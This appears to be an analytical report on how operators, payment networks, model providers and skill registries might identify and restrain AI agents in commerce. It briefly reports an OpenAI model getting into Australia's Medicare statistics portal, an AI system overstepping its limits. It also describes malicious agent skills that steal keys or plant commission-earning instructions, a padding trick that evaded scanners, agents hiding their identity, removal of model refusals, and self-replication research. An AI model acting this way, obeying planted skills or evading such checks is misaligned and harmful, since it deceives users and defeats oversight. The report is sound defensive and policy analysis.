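In August 2026 Cloudflare began to give agents that run on its platform a stable identity and a way to pay. PYMNTS's *Cloudflare Issues AI Agents a Wallet and Identity* (2026) describes Cloudflare Wallets and a payment service, which let agents spend within limits that their creators set. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said the identity could provide "a link to the human or organization that owns them". For a seller, the same company could both recognise the agent and know its spending limits, two checks that otherwise happen in different places. But an OpenClaw owner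 whose agent runs on a laptop would have to move it to Cloudflare to benefit.

Any site could also ask for identification directly. The identity company Proof has published x401, a protocol that, according to Daodu, lets websites demand proof of whom an agent represents. The person behind the agent must have passed a check against a government document and given a biometric signature. That is a far stronger link than a web domain, but for most small purchases it is probably more than either side would accept.

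### Amazon and JPMorgan shut the door

Amazon blocked Meta's Muse about two weeks after its launch on 8 September. According to Daodu, users who send Muse to Amazon now see a warning that access by an unauthorised AI agent breaks the site's terms. Amazon complains that Meta never told it about the integration and that Muse doesn't identify itself as an agent while browsing. Meta replies that Muse can't see passwords or payment details and that the user must approve every purchase. Amazon can't check either safeguard, since both operate inside Muse.

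JPMorgan Chase has gone further and barred all outside agents from customers' accounts. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, cited the difficulty of verifying an agent's identity and the question of who would be liable.

These bans show that a large operator can act without waiting for a standard and can detect at least some agents that don't declare themselves. Amazon's ban is easier to get round than JPMorgan's, because Muse's users can buy most things from another shop. They seem to have done so, since Muse passed 10 million users about a month after Amazon's block and in late November placed more than half of the agent orders that Forter tracked. A JPMorgan customer would have to change banks, or give the agent a password and hope that the bank mistakes it for its owner. Sharing a password is less safe than having an official way in for agents, because the bank's records would show the customer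 making every payment.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon has had less success in court. Its public dispute with the AI company Perplexity began in November 2025 (Campbell, 2026, *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*). The dispute concerns the Assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser, which can shop on Amazon for its user. In March 2026 a district court issued a preliminary injunction barring the Assistant from Amazon accounts while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, overturned the injunction on 4 August.

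The ruling depended on how the Assistant works, which Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, sets out:

1. The browser on the user's own computer loads a page from Amazon.
2. The Assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back instructions for where to go next.
4. The Assistant carries them out in the user's browser.

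Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. To win under the federal hacking law, Amazon had to show that Perplexity itself had intentionally accessed Amazon's computers without permission. The judges held that it is the user who accesses Amazon, using the Assistant as a tool. Amazon's claim under California's computer crime law failed for the same reason.

Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling the Assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The appeals court found only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the hacking claims, and it sent the dispute back to the district court, where the case continues.

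Amazon's loss on appeal seems to have a narrower practical effect than Rijo suggests. He warns that no statute now lets retailers bar agent traffic, but Amazon may still set terms of service, and it blocked Muse seven weeks after the ruling. Amazon did lose an easy way to punish a company whose agent gets past such a block. On the court's reasoning, the person who broke in would be Amazon's own customer, whom Amazon can suspend but presumably doesn't want to sue.

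The reasoning may not cover every kind of agent either. If an agent runs in a browser on its developer's servers, those servers do contact Amazon's, and a court could decide that the developer is the one gaining access. Developers would then have a legal reason to run agents on users' machines, where a site has fewer clues that the visitor is software.

### Safety or self-interest?

All of these operators have a plausible safety reason to turn agents away, and all of them could make money by doing so:

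| Operator | Safety reason | Possible commercial gain |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | It can't tell who is buying or whether they approved | Shoppers use its own assistant and see its adverts |
| JPMorgan | It can't verify the agent and may be liable | Customers keep using its own app |
| Card networks | Unregistered agents make fraud and disputes harder to resolve | Agents pay by card and not in stablecoins |
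| Cloudflare | Sites can't tell a customer's assistant from a fraudster | More developers run their agents on its platform |

The companies are fairly open about their commercial interest in controlling agents. PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026) argues that the most valuable position in business payments is shifting to whoever decides what agents may do. Mastercard's chief executive told analysts that "cards will prevail in an agentic world", according to Digital Transactions' *Mastercard Focuses on Gains in Crypto And Agentic Commerce* (2026). Amazon has put its own assistant, Alexa, inside its search bar, so it competes with the agents it excludes. The Ninth Circuit said that the ban on Perplexity's agent "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides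 Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

Even rules that treat everyone alike can favour large firms. If certification cost $10,000 per agent, Meta could spread that over 10 million Muse users at a tenth of a cent each, while someone who had built an agent for one bookshop would pay the whole sum. The Know Your Agent plan allows an agent to be linked to a cardholder, not only to a company. This could let people who run their own agents take part, depending on certification rules that the three companies haven't yet agreed.

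The case for letting these firms act is that nobody else can do it soon. Reid and colleagues say that controls in open environments depend on public infrastructure, much of which doesn't exist yet. Banks, card networks and shops already have contracts with the people behind many agents, and they can change their rules in weeks. Muse caught on within weeks, so if an official standard took several years, habits in the market might already be settled when it arrived.

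That argument supports refusing agents that won't identify themselves, but it gives much less support to banning every outside agent or requiring agents to use the operator's own wallet. An operator that mainly wanted safety could publish its requirements, hold its own agents to them and admit any rival's agent that met them. Competition between operators would also discourage broader restrictions, because a shop that turned away well-identified agents would lose their orders to one that accepted them.

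Amazon's dispute with Meta could become a fairly clean test of whether websites will admit agents that identify themselves. Amazon's two stated complaints are that Muse doesn't identify itself and that Meta gave no notice. Meta could fix the first by signing Muse's requests and the second by sending an email. If Meta did both and offered proof that the user had approved each purchase, Amazon would need a new safety reason to keep Muse out.

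## Could model providers, cloud hosts and tool registries cut agents off?

When Amazon blocked Muse, the agent's users could buy from another shop. But if Muse's model stopped answering, Muse couldn't shop anywhere, because it couldn't plan its next step. The services that an agent runs on therefore look like stronger chokepoints than the shops it visits. They include the company that supplies its model, the host that rents out its server, and the registries it gets tools from. How strong they really are depends on how quickly an owner can replace them:

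| Operator | What it sees | What it can refuse | Activity it reaches | How an owner can replace it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | All text that passes through its model | Requests from an account | Agents that rent its model | Another provider, or an open-weight model |
| Cloud host | Who pays, how much computing they use, which addresses the server contacts | Use of the server | Agents on its machines | Another host, or a computer at home |
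| Tool registry | The packages it lists and the accounts that uploaded them | A listing | New downloads from that registry | Another registry, a direct download, or a tool the agent writes itself |

### How a model provider stops an agent

An agent with a rented model needs the provider every time it plans a step. The software around the model, which Reid and colleagues call the harness, sends the provider the agent's instructions, the conversation so far and the result of the last action. Before the model answers, the provider checks that the account is in good standing and may screen the text for forbidden uses. If the provider has suspended the account, the agent gets no answer and stops, though any agents it hired through other accounts keep working.

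A model provider sees far more than a shop or a card network does, because it handles the agent's instructions and every message the agent reads. It could also notice the same hidden instruction reaching thousands of unrelated customers, which no single firm could see in its own logs. But it can't verify that what it reads is true. If the translator promises that a person will proofread the work, the provider can't tell whether that person exists.

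The provider may not know who is behind the account either. Chan and colleagues point out that some online services can trace an action only to a pseudonymous user, not to a legal entity. If a company builds an agent service on a rented model, the provider may see a single account for thousands of principals.

### Bans and mistaken bans

Model providers already suspend accounts in large numbers. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million the company reported for the previous six months. Anthropic bans people for breaking its usage policy or terms of service, or for signing up from a country it doesn't serve. It doesn't say how many of these accounts ran agents, or how many people came back under a new account.

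Some bans were mistakes. Anthropic granted 42,000 of the 398,000 appeals in the same period, or just over one in ten. If the bans that nobody appealed were wrong just as often, about 1.2 million bans would have been mistakes. The true number is probably much lower, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal.

A mistaken suspension can disrupt a whole company. In April 2026 Anthropic suspended more than 60 accounts at Belo, an Argentine financial technology firm. According to the OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026), the suspension cut employees off from important workflows and data. NDTV reports that Anthropic said in its notice that its team had reviewed the automated signals, so human review doesn't seem to have caught the error. Belo publicly complained that it could appeal only through an online form. Anthropic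 later restored access, and Tom's Hardware found no explanation beyond a false positive. OpenAI has also wrongly suspended some users and then restored their accounts, according to its status page.

### Making outside agents more expensive

A provider can also discourage a class of agents without banning anyone. Until April 2026, people could run OpenClaw on a flat-rate Claude subscription for as little as $20 a month. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) reports that Anthropic ended this over a weekend. Owners could still use Claude with OpenClaw, but they had to pay for what they used. The Next Web (2026) reports that costs rose as much as fiftyfold for thousands of users.

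Anthropic's stated reason was capacity, not safety. Agents can run all day, and an Anthropic manager said the company's subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools". In May the company partly reversed the change by giving subscribers a separate monthly credit for outside agents, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026).

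The episode shows that a provider can change the terms for outside agent software within days. But a higher price, much like a flat charge on requests, falls on heavy users whether or not they are honest. It also gives owners a reason to leave. Some OpenClaw users looked into running models on their own machines, and OpenAI offered new business customers two free months of Codex, its rival coding agent.

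### What OpenAI's 35-second stop covers

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. The system covers all the company's research jobs that run models, including training and tests in which agents act. If the system fails, the models' output stops too.

OpenAI has much more control over its own research jobs than over its customers' agents. It owns the computers that run the research and needs nobody's permission to stop the work. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* says that these research settings differ from how customers use its released models. OpenAI can refuse to answer a customer's agent, but the customer keeps the harness, the memory and the wallet, and can connect them to another company's model.

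The 35 seconds also start only when someone decides to act. OpenAI took nearly two months to notice that its model had got into Australia's Medicare statistics portal. A faster stop would have made little difference there without faster detection.

### What a cloud host can learn without reading

A cloud host rents out the server where an agent's harness runs, and sometimes the chips that run its model too. To open an account, a customer typically gives an email address, a phone number and a payment card. The host learns that the card works, but not whether the customer is its rightful owner. Larger customers who pay by invoice usually go through stricter checks.

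The host can learn a lot without opening any files. If the translator runs on a $10-a-month server, the host can see that the server contacts a model provider every few seconds, day and night, and that it also contacts a blockchain service and dozens of small businesses. That looks like a trading agent. But encryption hides the messages, and an honest translator would produce much the same pattern as a fraudulent one. An agent that runs an open-weight model on rented chips wouldn't contact a model provider, so the host would see only heavy use of the chips. Some hosts also rent out machines with encrypted memory, which even their own engineers can't read.

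A host therefore usually has to rely on complaints, which don't always work. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that a server used in a malware campaign against OpenClaw users was still active more than three months after researchers first exposed it.

Proposed rules requiring hosts to check their customers have focused on other dangers. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report some who train large AI models. By mid-2025 the department had not finalized the rule, and President Trump had revoked the order behind the part on AI training. Even a final rule would have done little about the translator, which does not train models and may belong to an American.

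A host is also easy to replace. OpenClaw keeps an agent's instructions and memory in text files, so an owner who loses a server but has a backup can copy them to another host or a laptop.

### The malicious skills of 2026

A skill is a folder containing instructions for an agent to carry out a task, and sometimes scripts to run. The agent follows the instructions with whatever permissions it already has, so an attacker can use a malicious skill without finding a flaw in the agent's software. People share skills through registries. The best known is ClawHub, the registry for OpenClaw.

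Attackers began publishing malicious skills for OpenClaw within weeks of its release. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) dates the first to 27 January and counts 386 by early February. A single account published 354 of them, which were downloaded almost 7,000 times. The attackers disguised the skills as useful tools, often for cryptocurrency trading, and told users to install a supposedly required program that stole passwords and wallet keys.

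*ASTELD* (2026) reports that the count rose from 341 skills in one security company's first audit to more than 824 in another's, and then to 1,184. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) attributes those 1,184 to twelve accounts. Anyone with a week-old account could publish, and nobody checked publishers' identities.

Even without identity checks, a limit on uploads would have made the campaign harder. If ClawHub had allowed only ten skills per new account, the attackers would have needed 119 accounts instead of twelve. They could have opened the accounts in advance, but more than a hundred accounts publishing similar skills might have been easier to notice.

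### Signing a tool

Signing lets an agent's owner check that a tool is exactly what its publisher released. It uses the same kind of key pair as a signed web request:

1. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file in the package.
2. The publisher signs the list of hashes with a private key.
3. The owner's software recomputes the hashes after the download and checks the signature.
4. If anyone has changed a file since the publisher signed it, the check fails and the software refuses to install the tool.

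Hashes alone give less protection than signatures. An intruder who controlled a registry could replace a file and its hash together, but would need the publisher's private key to forge a signature. ClawHub's API supplies hashes, and Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, used them to check some of their copies.

Signing would not have stopped the 2026 campaign, because the attackers published their own skills and could have signed them. Signing also covers only what is in the package. Unit 42 describes a skill called money-radar that posed as a financial adviser. Each time someone used it, the agent fetched a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website and followed an instruction to recommend them through links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list at any time without editing the skill. A registry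 could ban skills that load new material after installation, but that would also exclude legitimate skills that need current prices.

### Vetting new skills

Vetting means checking a skill before people install it. ClawHub added automatic scanning after the first attacks, and Yang and colleagues list three open-source scanners it now uses. Some scanners search for fixed warning signs, such as a command that downloads and runs a program. Others use a language model to check whether the skill's behaviour fits its stated purpose. But SkillsMP, which indexes more than four million skill files, has no scanner.

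Yang and colleagues tested six scanners on 1,147 skills. The best one that any registry uses missed 4.9% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 17.8% of harmless ones. A scanner called skill-vetter, which no registry uses, missed 7.0% but wrongly flagged only 6.3%.

False alarms matter because most skills are harmless. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) confirmed 627 malicious skills in a ClawHub collection of 66,157, or just under 1%. Applying the two scanners' error rates to that collection, and treating all the other skills as harmless, gives:

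| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best scanner in use at a registry | 596 of 627 | 11,664 | 5% |
| skill-vetter | 583 of 627 | 4,128 | 12% |

The real figures could be quite different, since researchers built many of the test skills themselves. But warnings on ClawHub are frequent. One of its scanners, made by NVIDIA, advises against installing 45.8% of the skills it has checked, and users who see that advice so often will probably learn to ignore it.

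Many false alarms come from scanners that flag any access to passwords, even though a skill that manages someone's calendar, for instance, has to log in to it. In other cases, a scanner detected malicious behaviour but rated it too mild to block. Yang and colleagues improved skill-vetter's accuracy in eight of nine settings just by rewriting its instructions, so some of these errors look easy to fix.

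Attackers also adapt to evade security checks. One skill that Unit 42 studied passed ClawHub's checks even though it contained a malicious command. The command was followed by 22 megabytes of meaningless characters, which made the file too large for many scanners to process. *MalSkills* (2026) reports 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in three registries that all advertise security checks.

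### How fast did bad skills disappear?

Removal took anywhere from days to months, depending on who reported the skill and where copies were stored:

| Skills | What happened |
|---|---|
| First wave on ClawHub | The first appeared on 27 January. By 3 February ClawHub had deleted the main publisher's account, but most of the files were still in its public GitHub repository after repeated reports |
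| The skill with 22 megabytes of padding | Researchers exposed it in March. It was still available in mid-May, and OpenClaw deleted it after Unit 42 reported it |
| 157 skills in two other registries | The registries removed all of them after researchers reported them |
| 627 skills in the April collection | Only 23 were still identifiable on ClawHub on 15 July |

The third row comes from *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which checked 98,380 skills. Neither registry vetted skills centrally, but both acted on specific evidence. The last row shows only that nearly all the known bad skills were gone by July. It doesn't show that removal took three months, because the April collection includes all 354 skills from the publisher whose account ClawHub had deleted in February.

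Bad skills can also come back after removal. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) found attackers republishing the same skill under new names or from new accounts, which is whitewashing applied to tools. A registry can block exact copies by their hash, but attackers can evade this by changing one character.

Deleting a listing doesn't protect people who have already installed the skill. To protect them, the registry needs a revocation list of withdrawn versions, identified by hash, and every agent's harness has to check the list before using a skill. A harness that can't reach the list must either stop using its skills or risk running a withdrawn one. Even immediate revocation may come too late. Unit 42 found skills that scheduled a task on the owner's computer, and the task kept contacting the attackers' server after the skill was gone.

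### When AI helps write the tools

Registries have to check a rapidly growing supply of tools. In a study of public MCP servers, *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, found that the number of public tools grew from about 4,900 in January 2025 to 177,000 in February 2026. Over the same period, the share of new servers with signs of AI help rose from 6% to 62%. Across all 19,388 servers in the study, the share was 28%.

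Stein counted a project as using AI coding agents if its first month contained any trace of one, such as a label naming an agent as co-author, an agent's settings file, changes made from an agent's account, or a comment mentioning an agent. The method misses developers who leave no trace, so the real share is probably higher. But a settings file shows only that someone used an AI tool on the project, not that AI wrote most of it. Part of the rise could also come from coding agents that have begun to label their work automatically.

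AI help makes new tools easier to build for everyone, including a publisher whose last one was banned. It doesn't make a tool malicious, and it may help honest developers avoid mistakes. Servers that can make payments, which most need careful vetting, also grew from 47 to 1,578 in the same 13 months.

Registries could eventually become less important, because an agent that can write its own tools doesn't need to download them. Stein expects that monitoring public tools will stop being useful if agents start to build their own as they need them. General-purpose tools, which made up half of server downloads by early 2026, also weaken a registry's power. An agent that can control a web browser can often do without a specialised tool that a registry has withdrawn.

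### When everyone depends on the same few operators

The fewer operators there are, the more agents each one can stop, whether or not it should. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that in June 2026 the American government barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to the two models, and the company disabled both. That decision about one supplier cut off businesses in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region that had broken no rule. Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 by 1 July, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. UC Today's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* puts the interruption at 19 days and says that businesses in the two regions had no recourse.

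A compromise could spread just as widely, because an intruder who took over a popular registry could send a harmful update to every agent that installs updates automatically. Shared security tools create a similar risk. ClawHub and another registry, SkillMD, both use NVIDIA's scanner, so a skill designed to fool it has a better chance of getting into both. Claude accounted for 69% of the MCP servers in which Stein found signs of AI help, so a mistake it tends to make could turn up in thousands of tools.

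A safety system can also become a single point of failure. If a provider stopped its customers' agents whenever that system broke, as Control Room does for research jobs, one fault would stop every agent that relies on the provider's models.

The usual protection against losing a supplier is to have a second one. If two model providers are each unavailable 1% of the time, for unrelated reasons, an agent that depends on one of them loses about 88 hours a year, while an agent that can switch between them loses less than one hour. With a second provider, Belo could have kept working through its mistaken suspension, but a dishonest translator could also keep cheating after a justified one.

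Providers could close this gap by sharing lists of banned customers, but this would also spread mistakes, as joint expulsions by the card networks would. If other providers had copied Anthropic's bans in the first half of 2026, the owners of the 42,000 accounts it later restored could have lost access to every major model while they waited for an answer. A shared list would be easier to defend if it contained only serious cases that a person had reviewed, and if a successful appeal to one provider removed the name everywhere. Belo's case suggests that someone other than the person who reviewed the ban should decide the appeal.

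With narrower sanctions, a firm that had done nothing wrong would also lose much less while it appealed. If one employee's account looks suspicious, a provider could suspend that account and leave the firm's other 60 running. It could also stop an agent from calling payment tools while still letting it answer questions, though an owner could get round this by having the harness make payments without calling the model.

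## Which agents would the controls miss?

Someone who runs an agent on an open-weight model on a home computer needs neither a model provider nor a cloud host. If the agent also pays from its owner's wallet and shops on websites that mistake it for a person, few companies could stop it.

Five groups of agents are hard for the controls to reach: those on private machines, those that pay from self-held wallets, those that pass as people, those in countries that don't cooperate, and those that keep running after their principal has lost control of them. The groups overlap, and nobody has measured any of them directly. The available figures count related things, such as downloads or payments.

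### Open-weight models and private machines

On 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a joint report on American firms' use of Chinese open-weight models. They found this use widespread but hard to track, because a firm can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it on inside another product. For example, Anysphere built the main model in its coding tool Cursor on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and this became public only after an outside developer noticed. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from the leading open-model site over the preceding year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). DoorDash told the committees that it had put 25 families of Chinese models to more than trivial use, and Airbnb's customised models handle about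 80,000 customer interactions a day.

These firms are easy to find, though. Airbnb runs its models on an American provider's servers and has bank accounts and a legal department. Open weights remove only one point of control, the company that would otherwise supply the model.

The same caution applies to figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers use hundreds of hosted models. Open-weight models processed nearly a third of its tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) by late 2025, according to Mozilla figures in Business Standard (2026). Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that by July 2026 its five most-used models were all Chinese and open-weight. But a developer who uses OpenRouter still depends on a company that can close the account. Open models also earn only 4% of the world's AI revenue, according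 to Open Source For You's *Mozilla Challenges Monopolies With Inaugural State of Open Source AI Report* (2026).

The best evidence on private machines comes from SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a study with the internet-scanning company Censys. Over 293 days, the researchers looked for servers running Ollama, a program for using open-weight models on one's own hardware. They found 175,108 in 130 countries, and nearly half could call tools, which an agent needs to act. More than a third appeared only once, while 13% produced three-quarters of the observations. About a third were hosted by the largest cloud companies, so not all were in homes.

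Ollama normally accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, so the scan could find only servers whose owners had changed that setting. The total number of private model servers is probably much larger than the scan found, but the number that run trading agents could be much smaller, because many people use Ollama just to chat or experiment.

### Self-held wallets

Two studies of x402 suggest that agents with their own wallets still move very little money. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) counted 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million on the Base network over 280 days. About 85% of the payments went from a wallet to itself or to another wallet in the same linked group. The researchers could trace only $188,000 to a named service, and estimated that at most $20.3 million could be independent trade.

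Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, covered three blockchains and tried to separate agents from ordinary scripts. Hodge removed self-payments and other suspicious flows, then judged that agents accounted for between 0.6% and 7.5% of the remaining $25.6 million. That is at most $1.9 million since May 2025, equivalent to fewer than 10,000 purchases of the average size made by Muse's users. Hodge's test may miss agents that keep buying one service at a fixed price, and neither study covers wallets that pay outside x402.

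### Agents that pass as people

Agents that don't declare themselves are probably the largest group by number of orders. DataDome, which sells bot detection, reports that 80% of AI agents don't properly identify themselves and that 80% of websites don't check. Some requests also declare a false identity. According to TechIntelPro (2026), DataDome found 16.4 million that falsely claimed to come from one of Meta's crawlers. HUMAN Security, another detection company, acknowledges in *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) that self-declared identity is an unreliable basis for counting operators. Both companies count all kinds of requests, not just orders, and most automated visitors read pages without buying anything.

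Websites can sometimes detect agents that don't declare themselves. In *FP-Agent* (2026), Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria had seven browsing agents and 56 students book a flight, shop and post in a forum on a test website. Cloudflare's detection caught one of the seven agents. The researchers' own classifier, which also used how visitors type, scroll and move the mouse, caught all seven. In *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), a classifier that combined several kinds of signals separated agents, crawlers and people with 100% accuracy. Both teams used their own test sites and only six or seven kinds of agent. Wang and colleagues also warn that future agents may behave more like people.

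Detection also works to some extent outside the laboratory, as Amazon's block on Muse showed. Agents that few people use are likely to be the hardest to recognise, because detection companies have little data on them.

### Uncooperative countries and abandoned agents

A little over 30% of the exposed Ollama servers were in China (The Hacker News, 2026). But a server's location doesn't show where its owner lives, or whether the local authorities would help a foreign investigator. China's government also wants to control AI at home. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that it is committed to both open models and security, and hasn't decided how to balance them. Restricting new releases would not recall the copies that people already have. Nobody has counted the agents in places where the authorities would not respond to a request for help.

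Abandoned agents are equally hard to count, but many seem to be dead listings. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) examined 20,922 identities in the ERC-8004 registry that advertise MCP services. It linked them to 605 wallets, of which 445 were active. Some of the other agents may use wallets the study couldn't link to them, but an abandoned program usually stops once nobody pays for its server, unless it can pay the bills itself.

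### Can an agent copy itself and pay its own way?

A self-sustaining agent would have to earn money, buy computing power with it, copy itself and keep doing all this when something went wrong. Researchers have demonstrated some of these steps separately, but not a population of agents that survives in the real economy without help.

Copying has the most evidence behind it. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) describes tests in which models copied themselves to other machines, though it notes that current systems may lack a lasting motive to do so. A person could supply the motive by instructing an agent to spread. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates autonomous replication as "speculative". That rating rests on two studies from 2025 with conflicting findings, and models have improved much since then.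 Neither study showed an agent that kept replicating while also having to find resources and avoid detection.

It looks feasible in principle for software to buy its own computing power. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes file-sharing servers that buy their own hosting and start new copies. A person starts the first server, and each copy inherits its economic settings. The researchers tested the software on replicas of the Bitcoin network and the server rental market, ahead of a full live launch.

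The published evidence is weakest on whether agents can earn enough to cover their own costs. In *OpenLife* (2026), researchers ran agents for months on limited budgets. One agent, sami, collected its essays into a short book and put it on sale. On day 85 a stranger bought a copy for $5, the first money any of the agents had earned outside the tasks the researchers set. By then, a $10-a-month server would have cost about $28, before any charge for the model. More capable agents may earn much more, and an agent that stole its computing power would need no income.

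Even a profitable agent would depend on other people's services. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) argues that such agents are becoming feasible but would need suppliers of models and computing that accept cryptocurrency, because an agent can't easily open a bank account. Some suppliers already do. An agent with an open-weight model wouldn't need a model supplier, but the model would still have to run on somebody's machine. Any claim about whether large populations of such agents will form, or how fast they would grow, is conjecture.

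### What does 70% coverage mean?

Suppose that 70% of agents are identified, and that all agents trade equally often and meet at random. Both sides would then be identified in 49% of deals (0.7 × 0.7), only one side in 42%, and neither side in 9%. For both sides to be identified in 90% of deals, about 95% of agents would have to be identified.

The longer the chain of agents, the lower the chance that all of them are identified. If the bookshop's agent hires a translator, which hires a proofreader, which hires a formatting agent, the chance that all four are identified is 24%.

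But agents don't trade equally often or meet at random. These are the results for 70% coverage under other assumptions:

| Assumption | Both identified | One identified | Neither identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal trade, random meetings | 49% | 42% | 9% |
| Identified agents trade ten times as much | 92% | 8% | 0.2% |
| Unidentified agents trade ten times as much | 4% | 31% | 66% |
| Identified agents refuse the rest, and refused deals are lost | 84% | 0% | 16% |
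| Identified agents refuse the rest, and everyone finds another partner | 70% | 0% | 30% |

The second and third rows could describe the same market. If identified agents make the large purchases while unidentified ones send huge numbers of small requests, coverage could be 92% by value and 4% by number of requests. A coverage figure therefore means little unless readers know what was counted.

Refusal removes every deal between an identified agent and an unidentified one. But if the unidentified agents then trade with one another, deals in which neither agent is identified rise from 9% to 30% of the total.

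Refusal also gives owners a reason to register, since an unidentified agent loses 70% of its possible partners. This incentive is much weaker at the start because few identified agents would want to refuse first. At 30% coverage, an identified agent that refused all unidentified ones would lose 70% of its own possible partners.

Some deals need only one side identified. When the bookshop pays in advance, it mainly needs to know who the translator is, and it would be able to identify 70% of randomly chosen translators.

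### When does a stricter rule just move the harm?

Displacement happens when a rule drives people to a place it doesn't cover. Suppose a card network's new rule stops 100 frauds a month that cost victims $100 each, or $10,000 in total. If 40 of those frauds move to a payment method without refunds and take $200 each, victims there lose $8,000, and the rule still saves $2,000. If 60 move, victims there lose $12,000, and the rule increases total losses by $2,000. The rule reduces losses if the share of frauds that move, multiplied by the ratio of the new loss per fraud to the old, is less than one.

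Honest owners can move too. Suppose 1,000 of them find registration too much trouble and move their agents to the method without refunds, where each owner loses an extra $3 a month on average. That adds $3,000 in losses and turns the $2,000 saving into a $1,000 loss, even though only 40 fraudsters moved. How easily honest owners can register may therefore matter as much as how strictly the network treats unregistered owners.

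Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) warn that very restrictive payment rules could push agents into cryptocurrency, where there is less oversight. They suggest that AI companies train models to refuse cryptocurrency unless a person has explicitly told them to use it. That could work for rented models, but owners of open-weight models can train the refusals away. The House committees' report gives an example involving another kind of safeguard. An estimated $4,400 of work cut the refusal rate of a model from the Chinese company Zhipu from about 95% to between 3% and 6%.

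Nobody seems to have measured how many agents move out of the controls' reach when a rule tightens. The nearest evidence is about the incentive for agents to hide what they are. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, visited the 10,000 most popular websites with software that declared itself as ChatGPT's page-reading agent, and with identical software that looked like an ordinary browser. The sites refused the declared agent 21% of the time when they would have served the browser. They refused a bot with an unfamiliar name only 5.7% of the time, less often than the well-known AI agents. An agent that declares itself honestly therefore loses access to about a fifth of the popular web, though the study doesn't show that any operator stopped declaring its agent as a result.

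Much of this penalty falls on agents that can't prove their names. Chen and colleagues also sent Anthropic's real page-reading agent, whose internet address sites can verify, and it received 77% of the pages that sites had refused to their own declared copy. If that rate held for all the sites, refusals would fall from 21% to about 5%. A site that wants agents to be honest could start by admitting those that can prove who they are, and by giving people who run their own agents a way to do so.

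### Why partial coverage can be enough

A control can work against an agent it doesn't reach if it covers something the agent needs to cause harm, such as a victim's payment, a recipient's attention or a service the agent shares with others. Whoever controls that resource can limit the damage without knowing who runs the agent.

The controls would miss agents that can do harm without a willing counterparty. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks with an AI hacking tool that used a DeepSeek model, according to public reports that the House committees cite. Checks on buyers and sellers would not have protected those banks.

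Payment fraud fits the argument best. A dishonest translator can hide its model and its server, but it has to get customers to pay. Suppose it spends $20 to attract each customer, charges $80 and delivers nothing. If 95% of customers pay by a method that recovers 80% of stolen money, the translator keeps an average of $19.20 per customer, less than it spent. If it insists on a payment method without refunds and only the other 5% agree, it takes in an average of $4 for each customer it attracts. If only 70% of customers used the refundable method, the translator would keep $35.20 by accepting every method or $24 by insisting on no refunds, so the fraud would be profitable either way.

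Displacement is limited because a fraudster who moves elsewhere has to get the victim to move too. Buyers' agents told to find the lowest price may be easier to move than people, since a small discount might persuade them to pay in a riskier way. The bookshop can prevent this by fixing the permitted payment methods in software that the model can't change. Hodge found that 99.6% of the value paid through x402 settled in USDC, which Circle can freeze, but its freezes usually come too late to help with an $80 loss.

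**Mass solicitation** also passes the test, though the controls can hurt recipients who don't charge for requests. Suppose a sender makes $1,500 from ten million requests. If 90% of recipients charge a tenth of a cent per request, the sender will avoid them and make $150 from the remaining million. If each campaign costs $200 to set up, it is no longer profitable, so even the recipients who don't charge are safe. But if the sender can profitably send each of them several times as many requests, they will be worse off than before.

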